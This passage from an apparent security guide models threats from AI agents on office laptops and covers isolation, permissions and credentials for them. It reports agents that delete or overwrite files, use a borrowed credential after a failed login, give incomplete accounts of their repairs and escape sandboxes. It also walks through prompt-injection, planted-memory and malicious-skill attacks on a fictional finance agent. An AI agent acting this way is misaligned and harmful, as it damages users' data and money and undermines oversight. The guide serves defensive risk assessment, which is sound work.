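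The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. Guidance for a wider audience may follow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident guidance. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

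### How often agents exceed their scope

Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

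These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow the company to use their data. The rate across all sessions is probably much lower. People choose their own mode, so some of the difference between modes may come from the kind of work they do. Anthropic published the comparison to support making auto mode the default.

Tests in artificial environments give higher rates. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks without permission checks. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains, among the rubbish, the only copy of some production credentials. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model exceeded its scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing.

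*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second test by an overlapping team, found out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. It focused on the kinds of task that had caused the most trouble, so this figure isn't an estimate of the rate in normal use. Rates ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across combinations of agent and model. The choice of agent program explained 56% of the variation and the choice of model 21%.

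OpenHands with the GLM-5 model had the highest rate in the second test, even though OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first. The two tests used different tasks, different scoring rules and some different models. A company therefore can't pick a safe product from either ranking, but both are good reasons to test the whole agent rather than just the model.

The wording of a request also affects the rate. In 76 pairs of tasks, removing an explicit statement of what the user allowed raised it from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The effect can be much smaller when other features of the tasks vary as well, and for another model, GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the limits takes an employee one sentence and is worth doing, but the team shouldn't count it as a control.

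*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is more informative about impact than likelihood. It analysed 207 reports of agents harming files, some of them demonstrations by security researchers. Deletions made up 39% and writes, such as replacing a real file with placeholder text, made up 44%, so blocking only delete commands would miss much of the damage. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly restored.

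Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Rates from such tests don't transfer directly to office laptops. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the institute had allowed internet access and disabled some of the providers' safeguards to see the models' full capabilities.

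An accountant's agent normally has those safeguards and does more routine work, so harmful actions should be rarer. But it also has live credentials and real customer data, and often runs unsupervised, so a single failure could do more damage than in a well-isolated test.

### Software failure, insider risk or misaligned goals

Security specialists disagree about how to classify these incidents, and some see them as ordinary software failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures from GitHub issue trackers and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks rather than misuse. The causes included misread instructions and poor knowledge of the environment. This view fits the Yue and Mergify cases well, but it fits the token search less well because an ordinary program that fails to log in doesn't search for another credential.

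Some compare agents to insiders, meaning employees or contractors who cause harm through their legitimate access. Chris Harris of the security company DTEX told IT Brew that AI will become a bigger insider threat as companies adopt agents. The comparison is useful for thinking about access, since permission to use an account doesn't authorise every use of it. It is less useful for prevention, because the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent and hundreds of employees may be running the same model with the same weakness.

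A third explanation is that the agent is pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend. Before the disclosures of July to October, Anthropic wrote in its first account of auto mode that it didn't see models pursuing their own goals in practice. OpenAI's researchers have since attributed one of the disclosed incidents to training that rewarded the behaviour, according to Lebanon24. The endpoint cases described here can all be explained without a hidden goal, but training that rewards finished tasks could plausibly teach an agent to work around obstacles.

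All three views support the same basic controls: narrow permissions, blocks on irreversible actions, backups the agent can't reach and a way to stop it from outside. In May 2026, agencies from five countries issued guidance, quoted by TinyFish, that similarly puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

The company also needs records that don't depend on the agent's own account. Karakun (2026) describes a case in which Claude emptied two main branches during routine maintenance and made the damage worse with its first attempted repair. Claude then restored the files and reported what it had done, but it hadn't checked whether the deletions had effects elsewhere. One of them had triggered a production deployment, and only a failed build kept it from going live.

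Beyond these basics, each view leads to different controls:

| View | Additional controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software failure | Replay past failures as tests; roll back faulty versions | The same request can produce a different action next time |
| Insider risk | Give each agent its own account; require a second person for payments; flag unusual access | Discipline and staff training don't change the agent's behaviour |
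| Misaligned goals | Monitor with a different developer's model; test whether behaviour changes when the agent appears unobserved | Little evidence so far from office laptops |

For most companies, it is best to treat an agent's harmful actions as software failures at first, and to borrow account controls from insider-risk programmes. The case for controls against unintended goals is stronger when the agent works more independently. An agent that works overnight with administrator rights has more opportunity to act on such a goal than one that edits a single folder while its user watches.

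## Rating the threats: a worked example

A team that has mapped its agents and worked through both attacks and accidents will have more threats than it can deal with at once. It rates them to decide which to tackle first. A rating can't be more reliable than the threat description and figures it is based on.

### A finance analyst's laptop

Suppose a finance analyst has an agent that starts at 07:00 each weekday. It reads about 40 new emails and invoices, updates a spreadsheet of what the company owes, and drafts payments in the bank's web portal. At 09:30 the analyst checks the drafts and releases them. The company and all its figures are fictional.

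The agent uses the analyst's bank login, which can release payments of up to $10,000 each, and $40,000 a day in total, without a second person's approval. Larger payments also need a manager's approval. The agent's standing instructions prohibit it from releasing payments, but the bank's portal would allow it. The agent can also read the analyst's whole mailbox and send mail from it. It has a skill for reading scanned invoices and keeps notes on suppliers in a memory file.

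Some official advice would rule this agent out. On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices hardly fits that description. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), and many finance departments will probably use such agents anyway.

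### Writing the threats down

A threat is easiest to rate when its description includes a source, a path, an action and a consequence. "Prompt injection" alone is too vague to rate, because the same hidden text could make an agent change one cell in a spreadsheet or send $40,000 to a criminal.

For a first draft, the team can use the four classes of risk that Li and colleagues describe: prompt injection, harmful misoperation (which needs no attacker), malicious extensions, and ordinary deployment flaws such as weak authentication or leaked credentials. Asking what each would look like on the analyst's laptop might produce these six threats:

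| Threat | Source | Path | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked payment | Criminal posing as a supplier | Hidden text in an invoice, then the prompt, then the bank portal | The agent releases payments to the criminal | Up to $40,000 lost in a day |
| False account | Criminal posing as a supplier | Invoice, then the spreadsheet, then the analyst | The agent reports that a new bank account matches the records, and the analyst pays into it | One large payment lost |
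| Mail leak | Any outside sender | Email text, then the prompt, then outgoing mail | The agent forwards contracts and suppliers' bank details | Confidential data exposed |
| Bad skill update | Someone who controls the invoice skill | Update, then a script on the laptop | The script steals passwords and logged-in sessions | The attacker no longer needs the agent |
| Duplicate payment | No attacker | Reminder about a paid invoice, then the prompt, then the bank portal | The agent pays the invoice again | Staff time to recover the money |
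| Borrowed credential | No attacker | Failed login, then a search of shared folders | The agent finds a manager's login and uses it to finish the run | Payments go out without a real second approval |

Criminals were sending invoices with false bank details long before AI agents existed, but the false-account threat still belongs in the table because the analyst may check less carefully after reading that the details match.

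### Checking the list for gaps

The first draft will contain the threats people happened to think of. Published threat lists help a team find what it missed, although each list has its own gaps.

STRIDE is the oldest of them. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team considers all six wherever an arrow on its diagram crosses a trust boundary. When it considers repudiation at the bank portal, it finds a gap in the draft, because the bank's log shows the analyst's name whether the analyst or the agent released a payment. For denial of service, a huge attachment could stall the morning run, but the team leaves that off the register because the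 analyst could enter one day's payments by hand.

Bishop Fox argues that STRIDE fails for agents because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. Drawing the runtime, memory, model and tools separately solves much of that problem. STRIDE's six categories are also all based on attacks, which is a more serious weakness on an endpoint because analysts using them are unlikely to consider errors such as an agent paying the same invoice twice.

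OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) designed the entries around real incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused an assistant to leak data. The entry on memory and context poisoning reveals another gap in the draft. Auth0 explains this threat as planting bad data that leads to unsafe decisions later. For example, a hostile invoice could put a false bank account in the agent's supplier notes, where it would affect later payments.

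Some of OWASP's entries, such as insecure communication between agents and failures that spread across a network of agents, matter little for a single laptop. The list also covers honest mistakes poorly. Auth0 describes even the "rogue agents" entry as being about compromised agents, so an accidental duplicate payment has no obvious place in the list.

MITRE ATLAS is a much more detailed catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) applied it to four OpenClaw cases and identified seven new techniques. In one case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer placed instructions on a web page that led the agent to run a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future prompts, which let the researchers keep sending the agent commands from a server. This case is good evidence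 that the planted-memory threat is realistic.

ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity level, a field that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, while "realized" means that attackers have used it. MITRE treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, but it is a rough one, because attackers having used a technique at least once is weak evidence of how often it will reach this analyst's mailbox. ATLAS is more useful for finding controls, though the February table had none yet for an attacker changing an agent's configuration. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month and has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

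ATLAS describes adversaries, so it doesn't cover accidents. Once an attacker's program is running on the laptop, a team also needs ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, which covers ordinary intrusions such as stealing a browser session. The two now overlap more, since MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques in the 13 October version of ATT&CK.

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into layers and lists threats for each. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace where agents reach users. *MAESTRO v2* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), released in June for open peer review, has ten layers. This structure suits a company that builds its own agents, because it can trace a fault from one layer to the next and fix it where it starts. The analyst's employer bought its agent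 and can do little about poisoned training data or a compromised container image. Huang's monitoring layer is still worth reading because it includes the risk that logs leak confidential data.

The Five Eyes guidance has five broad categories of risk:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its job requires, such as a login that can release payments.
- **Design and configuration:** the setup is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only when the agent starts.
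- **Behaviour:** the agent acts in unexpected or harmful ways, with or without an attacker.
- **Structural:** connections between agents, tools and outside components let a fault or an attack spread.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish what caused an action or who was responsible for it.

The behaviour category fills the largest gap in the other lists. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied it to a case that ABC News reported on 10 August, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't reverse the removal.

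These categories are too broad to show how an attack works, and they overlap. In the guidance's example of a privilege risk, a procurement agent has wide access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to approve payments, while the logs look legitimate. That case could equally illustrate structural or accountability risk, so a long argument about which category a threat belongs in isn't worth a team's time.

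The table shows the closest match for each of the analyst's eight threats, including the two that the team added:

| Threat | STRIDE | OWASP | ATLAS | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked payment | Elevation of privilege | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection | Privilege |
| False account | Spoofing | Human-agent trust exploitation | Indirect prompt injection | Behaviour |
| Mail leak | Information disclosure | Agent goal hijack | Exfiltration via AI agent tool | Behaviour |
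| Bad skill update | Tampering | Supply chain | AI supply chain compromise | Structural |
| Duplicate payment | None | None | None | Behaviour |
| Borrowed credential | Elevation of privilege | Identity and privilege abuse | None, without an attacker | Behaviour |
| Shared login | Repudiation | No close match | None | Accountability |
| Planted memory | Tampering | Memory and context poisoning | AI agent context poisoning | Behaviour |

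### Which lists to use

For an agent on a laptop, a team can apply STRIDE at each trust boundary, then go through OWASP's ten entries and the behaviour and accountability categories from the Five Eyes guidance. STRIDE works from the diagram the team has already drawn. OWASP adds attacks specific to agents, and the behaviour category adds accidents.

ATLAS and ATT&CK are better used after the team knows which threats matter most. Their detail helps the team choose controls and write detection rules, but would slow down a first pass through every arrow on the diagram. Recording the matches may also help legally, as the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) that using OWASP's list and ATLAS may help a company show that it considered the risks.

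Most companies can skip MAESTRO unless they build systems of several agents. Bishop Fox expects teams to end up using it alongside STRIDE, and Agentic Threat Modeling's *Overview* presents it as a complement to OWASP's threat list. Both uses make sense for companies that build such systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing lists may miss some attacks unique to agents, so the team should keep any threat that fits none of the lists.

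### The chance of a hijack in a year

The team can now estimate how likely the hijacked payment is. Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, call methods for quantifying agent risk essential but leave them to future work. A simple calculation still helps, as long as everyone can see what went into it. All of these inputs are invented:

- The agent reads 40 items a day for 250 working days, or 10,000 items a year.
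- One item in 2,000 is hostile, which makes five attempts a year.
- Each attempt has a 5% chance of success.

Each attempt has a 95% chance of failing, so the chance that all five fail is 0.95^5, or about 77%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%. For a model against which only 1% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%.

The number of hostile items matters as much as the model does:

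| Hostile items (invented) | Attempts a year | Yearly chance at a 5% success rate | Yearly chance at a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 92% | 39% |

A vendor may publish a success rate for its model, but it can't know how much hostile mail this company receives. The company's own mail-filter records are probably the best starting point for estimating that amount, though they leave out whatever the filter missed. If the team's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the 23% could be 2.5% or 92%.

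### Attacks that succeed or fail together

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but hostile emails are often copies of each other. Suppose the 5% figure means that one hostile text in 20 always works on this agent and the other 19 never do. If all five attempts in a year use the same text, there is a 5% chance that all five succeed and otherwise none do, whereas the formula gives a 23% chance of at least one success. The average is 0.25 successes a year in both cases, so the formula overstates the chance of any successful attack in a year and understates how many there will be if one succeeds. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, as they did when CAISI repeated its tests.

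Laptops running the same agent don't fail independently either. Suppose a criminal sends the same hostile invoice to 20 analysts, with a 5% chance of taking control of each laptop. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and on average one laptop would be affected. If the invoice works on every laptop or on none, there is a 5% chance of losing control of all 20. With a $40,000 limit on each login, that could cost $800,000. The average loss is $40,000 either way, but a company that can absorb one such loss may not be able to absorb 20 at once.

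### An attacker who practises

A criminal who practises on a copy of the agent and sends only the invoice that works best can exceed the 5% success rate. If that invoice works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. When researchers adapted their attacks to the target, measured hijack rates rose by at least as much as this rise from 5% to 50%.

Even without an adaptive attacker, the test result may not carry over to the analyst's laptop. The Five Eyes agencies warn that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. The 23% figure is therefore at best an estimate for untargeted attacks.

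For a targeted attack, the team should assume that one of the attempts will succeed and estimate how likely anyone is to try. That likelihood depends partly on what a successful attacker would gain, and an agent that can release payments is an obvious target.

### Changing the likelihood or the impact

The team could reduce the risk of a hijacked payment by switching to the model with a 1% attack success rate, or by taking away the agent's bank login and having it list proposed payments in the spreadsheet for the analyst to enter.

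With the login, a successful hijack could cost the full daily limit of $40,000 before the analyst looks at 09:30. Without it, the team estimates $4,000 in staff time to investigate and correct the spreadsheet. Multiplying each cost by the yearly chance of a hijack gives an average yearly loss. Like the inputs, these results are invented:

| Model | With the bank login | Without the bank login |
|---|---|---|
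| 5% success rate | 23% × $40,000 = $9,200 | 23% × $4,000 = $920 |
| 1% success rate | 5% × $40,000 = $2,000 | 5% × $4,000 = $200 |

The better model makes a hijack less likely, but a successful one still costs $40,000. If the login is removed instead, hostile invoices take over the agent just as often, but the agent can no longer release any money.

Removing the login also costs money, because the analyst then has to enter payments by hand. If that takes 20 minutes a day at $50 an hour, it costs about $4,200 a year. With the weaker model, removing the login avoids an average loss of $8,280, so it is worth doing. With the better model, it avoids only $1,800, so a team that trusted the 1% figure might keep the login.

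The practising attacker changes that decision. If five adapted attempts give a 97% chance of success, removing the login avoids an average loss of about $35,000, whichever model the company chose. The team can also confirm the payment limit with the bank, which makes it a firmer basis for planning than next year's success rate, which nobody can confirm. These are good reasons to reduce the impact first and treat a better model as an extra. If the bank offers a login that can draft payments but not release them, the company could keep most of the convenience.

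These figures cover only money that the agent sends itself. Without the login, an invoice could still lead the agent to enter a false account in the spreadsheet, and the analyst might pay into it.

### The completed register

The Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The team in this example uses these bands:

| | Low | Medium | High |
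|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in a year | Below 5% | 5% to 25% | Above 25% |
| Impact | Below $5,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 | Above $50,000 |

The overall rating starts from the impact. It goes up one step if the likelihood is high and down one step if the likelihood is low, then up one step if the company probably couldn't undo the harm. It never goes above high or below low. Another company could reasonably choose different bands, but it should settle on its rule before rating any threats, or people will be tempted to adjust the rule to get the answer they expected.

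Only the hijacked payment has a calculated likelihood. The other ratings are the fictional team's judgement:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Can the company undo it? | Rating now | Rating without the bank login | First response and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked payment | Medium | Medium | No | **High** | Low | Remove the bank login (finance manager) |
| False account | Medium | High | No | **High** | **High** | Phone the supplier before paying into a new account (analyst) |
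| Bad skill update | Low | High | No | **High** | **High** | Fix the skill at a reviewed version (security team) |
| Planted memory | Low | High | No | **High** | **High** | Stop the agent saving bank details in memory (security team) |
| Mail leak | Low | Medium | No | Medium | Medium | Require approval for mail to new recipients (IT) |
| Duplicate payment | High | Low | Yes | Medium | Low | Match invoice numbers against past payments (analyst) |
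| Borrowed credential | Low | Medium | No | Medium | Low | Remove the manager's login from the shared folder (IT) |
| Shared login | Medium | Low | No | Medium | Medium | Give the agent its own account (IT) |

The better model alone would move the hijacked payment's rating from high to medium, because its likelihood would fall just below 5%. Removing the login moves the rating to low.

Three threats stay high without the login. With the false account and the planted memory, the analyst makes the payment, so restricting the agent's bank access has no effect. A phone call to the supplier would catch both if the analyst uses a number the company already had, not the one on the invoice. The bad skill update stays high because its script could steal the analyst's own bank session from the browser.

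### When to rate the threats again

In the Five Eyes example of the procurement agent, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only when it first deployed it. Other agents came to rely on it, and nobody reconsidered how much access it had. To avoid this, the finance team records four kinds of event that require a new rating:

| Event | Example on the analyst's laptop | What the team has to reconsider |
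|---|---|---|
| Model update | The vendor replaces the model | The 5% success rate came from the old model, so the team needs new test results |
| New or changed tool | The analyst adds a skill that looks up suppliers online | Web pages become a new source of hostile text, which may add threats to the register |
| New or changed credential | The bank raises the daily limit to $100,000 | The impact of a hijacked payment goes from medium to high |
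| New schedule | The agent also runs at weekends | A hijack on Saturday could repeat on Sunday and Monday before anyone looks, for a loss of up to $120,000 |

The vendor can change the model, and the bank can raise the payment limit, without anyone at the company touching the laptop. The team therefore adds the model version and the limit to the agent's inventory record, and someone checks both against the register each month.

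## Limiting what an agent can do: isolation, permissions and identity

The finance team reduced the damage a hijack could do by taking away one login. A company can limit which files, network connections and accounts an agent can use in the same way, but it first has to decide where the agent may run and whose access it will have.

### The deployment decision

A company has four main options: prohibit an agent, give it a dedicated machine or virtual machine, confine it to a sandbox on the employee's laptop, or let it use the employee's normal access. Official advice differs partly because the advisers had different agents in mind.

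In February 2026, Microsoft advised companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and to keep it off standard workstations. Its reasoning is that OpenClaw reads text and downloads code from strangers, and acts on both with valid credentials. Microsoft thinks most companies may do best not to deploy it. It advises those that want to evaluate OpenClaw to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data, and to expect to rebuild the machine regularly.

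This advice covers self-hosted runtimes. Microsoft treats managed assistants differently because the vendor maintains and updates the runtime, leaving the customer to control identities, connections and data.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend using agents for low-risk tasks and advise against giving any agent, whatever the product, broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, according to the notice from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. Most employees' normal access is broad, so this advice is a reason to avoid the fourth option even for a well-made commercial agent.

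Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is more willing to let companies experiment. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published in May, draws on the experience of companies such as Grab, Tencent and Microsoft. It recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance, and keeping the open-source version out of mission-critical systems. One reason is the number of known flaws. A public database listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April, over 100 of them rated high. Pirch and colleagues count just over 100 in total, so the number depends heavily on the source. Both figures also partly reflect how many researchers have been looking for them.

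For mission-critical work, IMDA recommends enterprise products with built-in identity management, policy enforcement and data controls. The main argument for managed use is that a company can set and check the limits centrally. NIST adds a practical reason in its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*. Many developers prefer to work locally and NIST expects local agents to persist, so it recommends running them in a hardened runtime or a tightly controlled container. A ban is also hard to enforce. The company that found 18,000 agents on its endpoints had approved only 300.

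Managed use is the better policy for coding and office agents that a company can configure centrally, while Microsoft's stricter advice still makes sense for OpenClaw, whose sandbox is off by default even in version 2.0. A company could divide its agents like this:

| Option | Agents it suits | What a hijacked agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Agents with no clear business use, or that need administrator rights | Nothing, if the ban works |
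| Dedicated machine or virtual machine | OpenClaw and its relatives; agents that run unattended | The agent's own accounts and anything its network connection allows |
| Sandbox on the laptop | Centrally managed coding and file agents | The folders and websites in its rules |
| Normal user access | Short, supervised tasks that involve no outside content | Everything the employee can reach |

The finance agent belongs in the second row because it reads invoices from strangers without supervision. IMDA also advises against building one all-powerful agent. If the company splits the work, the agent that reads invoices doesn't need access to the analyst's calendar or code.

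### How isolation works

A separate operating-system account is the simplest form of isolation. The operating system records who may read or change each file, so an agent running under its own account can't open the analyst's private documents. It can still read files that are open to every user, and it normally has the same network access as any other program. A flaw that gives the agent administrator rights would remove the barrier.

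A process sandbox applies rules to one program and everything it starts. When the program tries to open a file or network connection, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the request against the rules. If an agent writes a new script and runs it inside the sandbox, the script is confined too. The protection depends on how strict the rules are and which tools run inside the sandbox. In Codex, for example, MCP servers run outside it.

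A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. To escape, an attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of its connections to the host. A virtual machine gives stronger protection than a container, but it uses more memory and gives the company another operating system to update.

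IMDA warns that containers and virtual machines may not be enough without further safeguards. The reason it gives is the shared kernel, which applies only to containers, but the warning also holds for virtual machines because people weaken their isolation to make the agent useful.

Suppose the company moves the Monday forecast agent into a virtual machine. Three common conveniences could undo most of the benefit:

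- **Shared folders.** The employee wants the finished spreadsheet on the laptop, so they share their whole Documents folder with the virtual machine. The agent can now read or delete everything in it. It could also leave a script or a project settings file that runs outside the virtual machine when the employee opens it.
- **Network access.** The virtual machine uses the laptop's connection, which may include the company VPN. A hijacked agent could then contact internal websites, file servers and other laptops.
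- **Mounted credentials.** To avoid logging in again, the employee makes their home folder or SSH keys available inside. An attacker who takes over the agent can copy the keys and use them from anywhere.

For this job, the agent needs only one empty output folder and connections to its model provider and the weather service. Developers who use containers should also avoid mounting the Docker control socket, because a program that can use the socket can start a new container with access to the host's files.

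### When isolation fails

The isolation itself can have flaws. Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that researchers had shown how Claude Cowork could break out of its isolation and access files on a Mac. Anthropic partially mitigated the problem.

The researchers' finding means that, in the worst case, a Cowork agent could reach more than the folder its user selected, even though a security team might reasonably have listed only that folder. A team should therefore rate the agent twice, once assuming the isolation holds and once assuming it fails. Because Anthropic's mitigation was partial, a company using Cowork on Macs should ask Anthropic which attacks remain possible and keep its most sensitive files off those machines until it has an answer.

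Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw all enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. This makes failure more likely, because an attacker who takes control of that process may also be able to change the access check. They also found that secure operation required detailed knowledge and careful configuration, which may be too much to expect of an employee who installed the agent to save time.

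IMDA recommends putting critical controls, including outbound network rules, logging and the means of stopping the agent, where the agent can't change them. According to the National Law Review, incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to discard infrastructure after one use. Single-use infrastructure is reasonable for an AI laboratory, but rebuilding an office worker's virtual machine after each task would often be excessive. A weekly rebuild from a clean image is easier to justify, though the company has to review any agent memory it restores, because it could contain a planted instruction.

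A written rule also doesn't prove that a control works. IMDA notes that settings elsewhere in the system can stop a network restriction from taking effect, and recommends testing controls by attempting forbidden actions. For the forecast agent, a tester could try to read a file outside the output folder, connect to an unlisted website and change the agent's own settings.

The tester should run these attempts as ordinary commands inside the agent's environment, as well as asking the agent to perform them. If the tester only asks, the model may refuse, and the test will appear to pass even if the sandbox would have allowed the action.

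### Protections in Windows, macOS, Codex and Claude Code

Windows Sandbox, available in the Pro and Enterprise editions, opens a temporary virtual machine and deletes its contents when the user closes it. This is useful for opening an unfamiliar code repository, but awkward for an agent that needs to keep its memory. The sandbox's network connection is on by default, so a hijacked agent could still send out anything the employee had shared with it. Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many developers use, is a weaker barrier than it appears because Linux programs can normally access the Windows drives.

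macOS asks for permission before an app opens folders such as Desktop and Documents. The employee grants that permission to an app, so a coding agent started from a terminal can usually use whatever access the terminal already has. macOS also has a process sandbox built into its kernel, and both Codex and Claude Code can use it to confine shell commands.

Codex's usual sandbox lets shell commands write in the project folder and blocks their network access. Anthropic introduced a similar opt-in sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. Early versions of both sandboxes let commands read most of the disk by default. The write restrictions protected files outside the project folder from changes, but an agent could still find a key in one of them.

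These defaults can change with any release, so the team should run its tests on the installed version and repeat them after updates. It should also manage the settings centrally where the product allows it, because if employees can turn off the sandbox to finish a job, it will probably be off on some laptops.

### Network allowlists and read-only access

A network allowlist blocks every connection except those to approved destinations. Microsoft recommends one for machines that run agents. The forecast agent's allowlist would need only its weather service and model provider, so a hidden instruction to send the budget to an attacker's website would fail even if the model followed it.

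IMDA prefers a proxy, a program that all outgoing requests must pass through, to a simple firewall list. A firewall mainly controls which addresses an agent can contact, while a proxy can also limit how many requests the agent makes, inspect their contents and record them. To inspect encrypted traffic, the company normally has to install its own certificate in the agent's environment, which takes work to maintain and breaks some programs.

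An approved destination can still receive stolen data. If a coding agent is allowed to upload to GitHub, an attacker could tell it to upload the company's code to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the proxy would need to check the destination account or repository in each request. A short list of approved websites won't work for a browser agent that does open-ended research, so it is better to let the agent browse freely in an environment with no private data or logged-in accounts.

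Read-only access is a good default for files and accounts. It would have saved Summer Yue's email, and an agent that only summarises or suggests rarely needs more. The team can then let the agent write in one folder, or draft messages but not send them. Read-only access alone does not protect against data theft, so a team should also limit what the agent can read.

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can open several document stores. An agent that summarises documents in one store needs to read particular files there. It doesn't need to search the other stores, even if that would make the job easier.

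### Short-lived credentials and secrets outside the environment

Many agents use API keys or access tokens that work for anyone who holds them. People store them in settings files and, as NIST points out, often leave them unprotected in logs and other text files. If a key never expires, a copy taken today will still work next year.

Short-lived credentials give an attacker less time to use them. If a 15-minute token is stolen at a random moment, it will work for another seven and a half minutes on average. That is enough for an automated attack to copy a mailbox, so short-lived tokens also need narrow permissions. NIST also mentions the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard, which ties a token to a private key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Malware on the same laptop may still be able to use both.

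A stronger arrangement keeps the secret out of the agent's environment altogether. IMDA recommends what it calls credential injection. For an agent that reads a supplier database, it could work like this:

1. The agent prepares a request to the database with a placeholder where the password or token would normally go.
2. The request passes through a proxy that runs outside the agent's environment.
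3. The proxy checks whether this agent may make this request to this destination.
4. If so, the proxy gets the real credential from a secure store, adds it and sends the request.
5. The database returns the supplier's details, and the proxy passes them to the agent without the credential.

An attacker who copies every file in the agent's environment gets only the placeholder. The model can't leak the real credential either, because the credential never enters the prompt. This would have helped in Anthropic's case, where the agent searched for other tokens after a login error, but only if no other tokens had been within its reach.

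A hijacked agent can still use the proxy to do anything the rules allow. If the finance agent's real credential could release payments and the proxy didn't block that operation, hiding the credential would not protect the $40,000. Some older applications accept only a password typed into a login page, and adapting them to this method may cost more than giving the agent a separate, restricted account.

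IMDA recommends replacing credentials regularly, and immediately after suspicious behaviour or the discovery of a malicious skill. The company should test the replacement process in advance. If replacing the agent's key would also stop the payroll system, the agent and the payroll system are sharing a credential, which they shouldn't.

### Delegation and a borrowed session

An agent that works in an employee's logged-in browser acts under the employee's identity, which causes the shared-login problem in the finance team's register. It also has all the employee's permissions, though its task may need very few of them.

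Delegation gives the agent a credential of its own, linked to the person it works for. With suitable support from the bank, the finance agent's credential could contain these limits:

| | Borrowed session | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|
| Identity in the bank's log | Finance analyst | Invoice agent, acting for the finance analyst |
| Permitted actions | Everything the analyst can do | Read supplier details and draft payments |
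| Duration | Until the session ends | 07:00 to 08:00 |
| How to withdraw access | End the analyst's session or change the password | Cancel the agent's credential |

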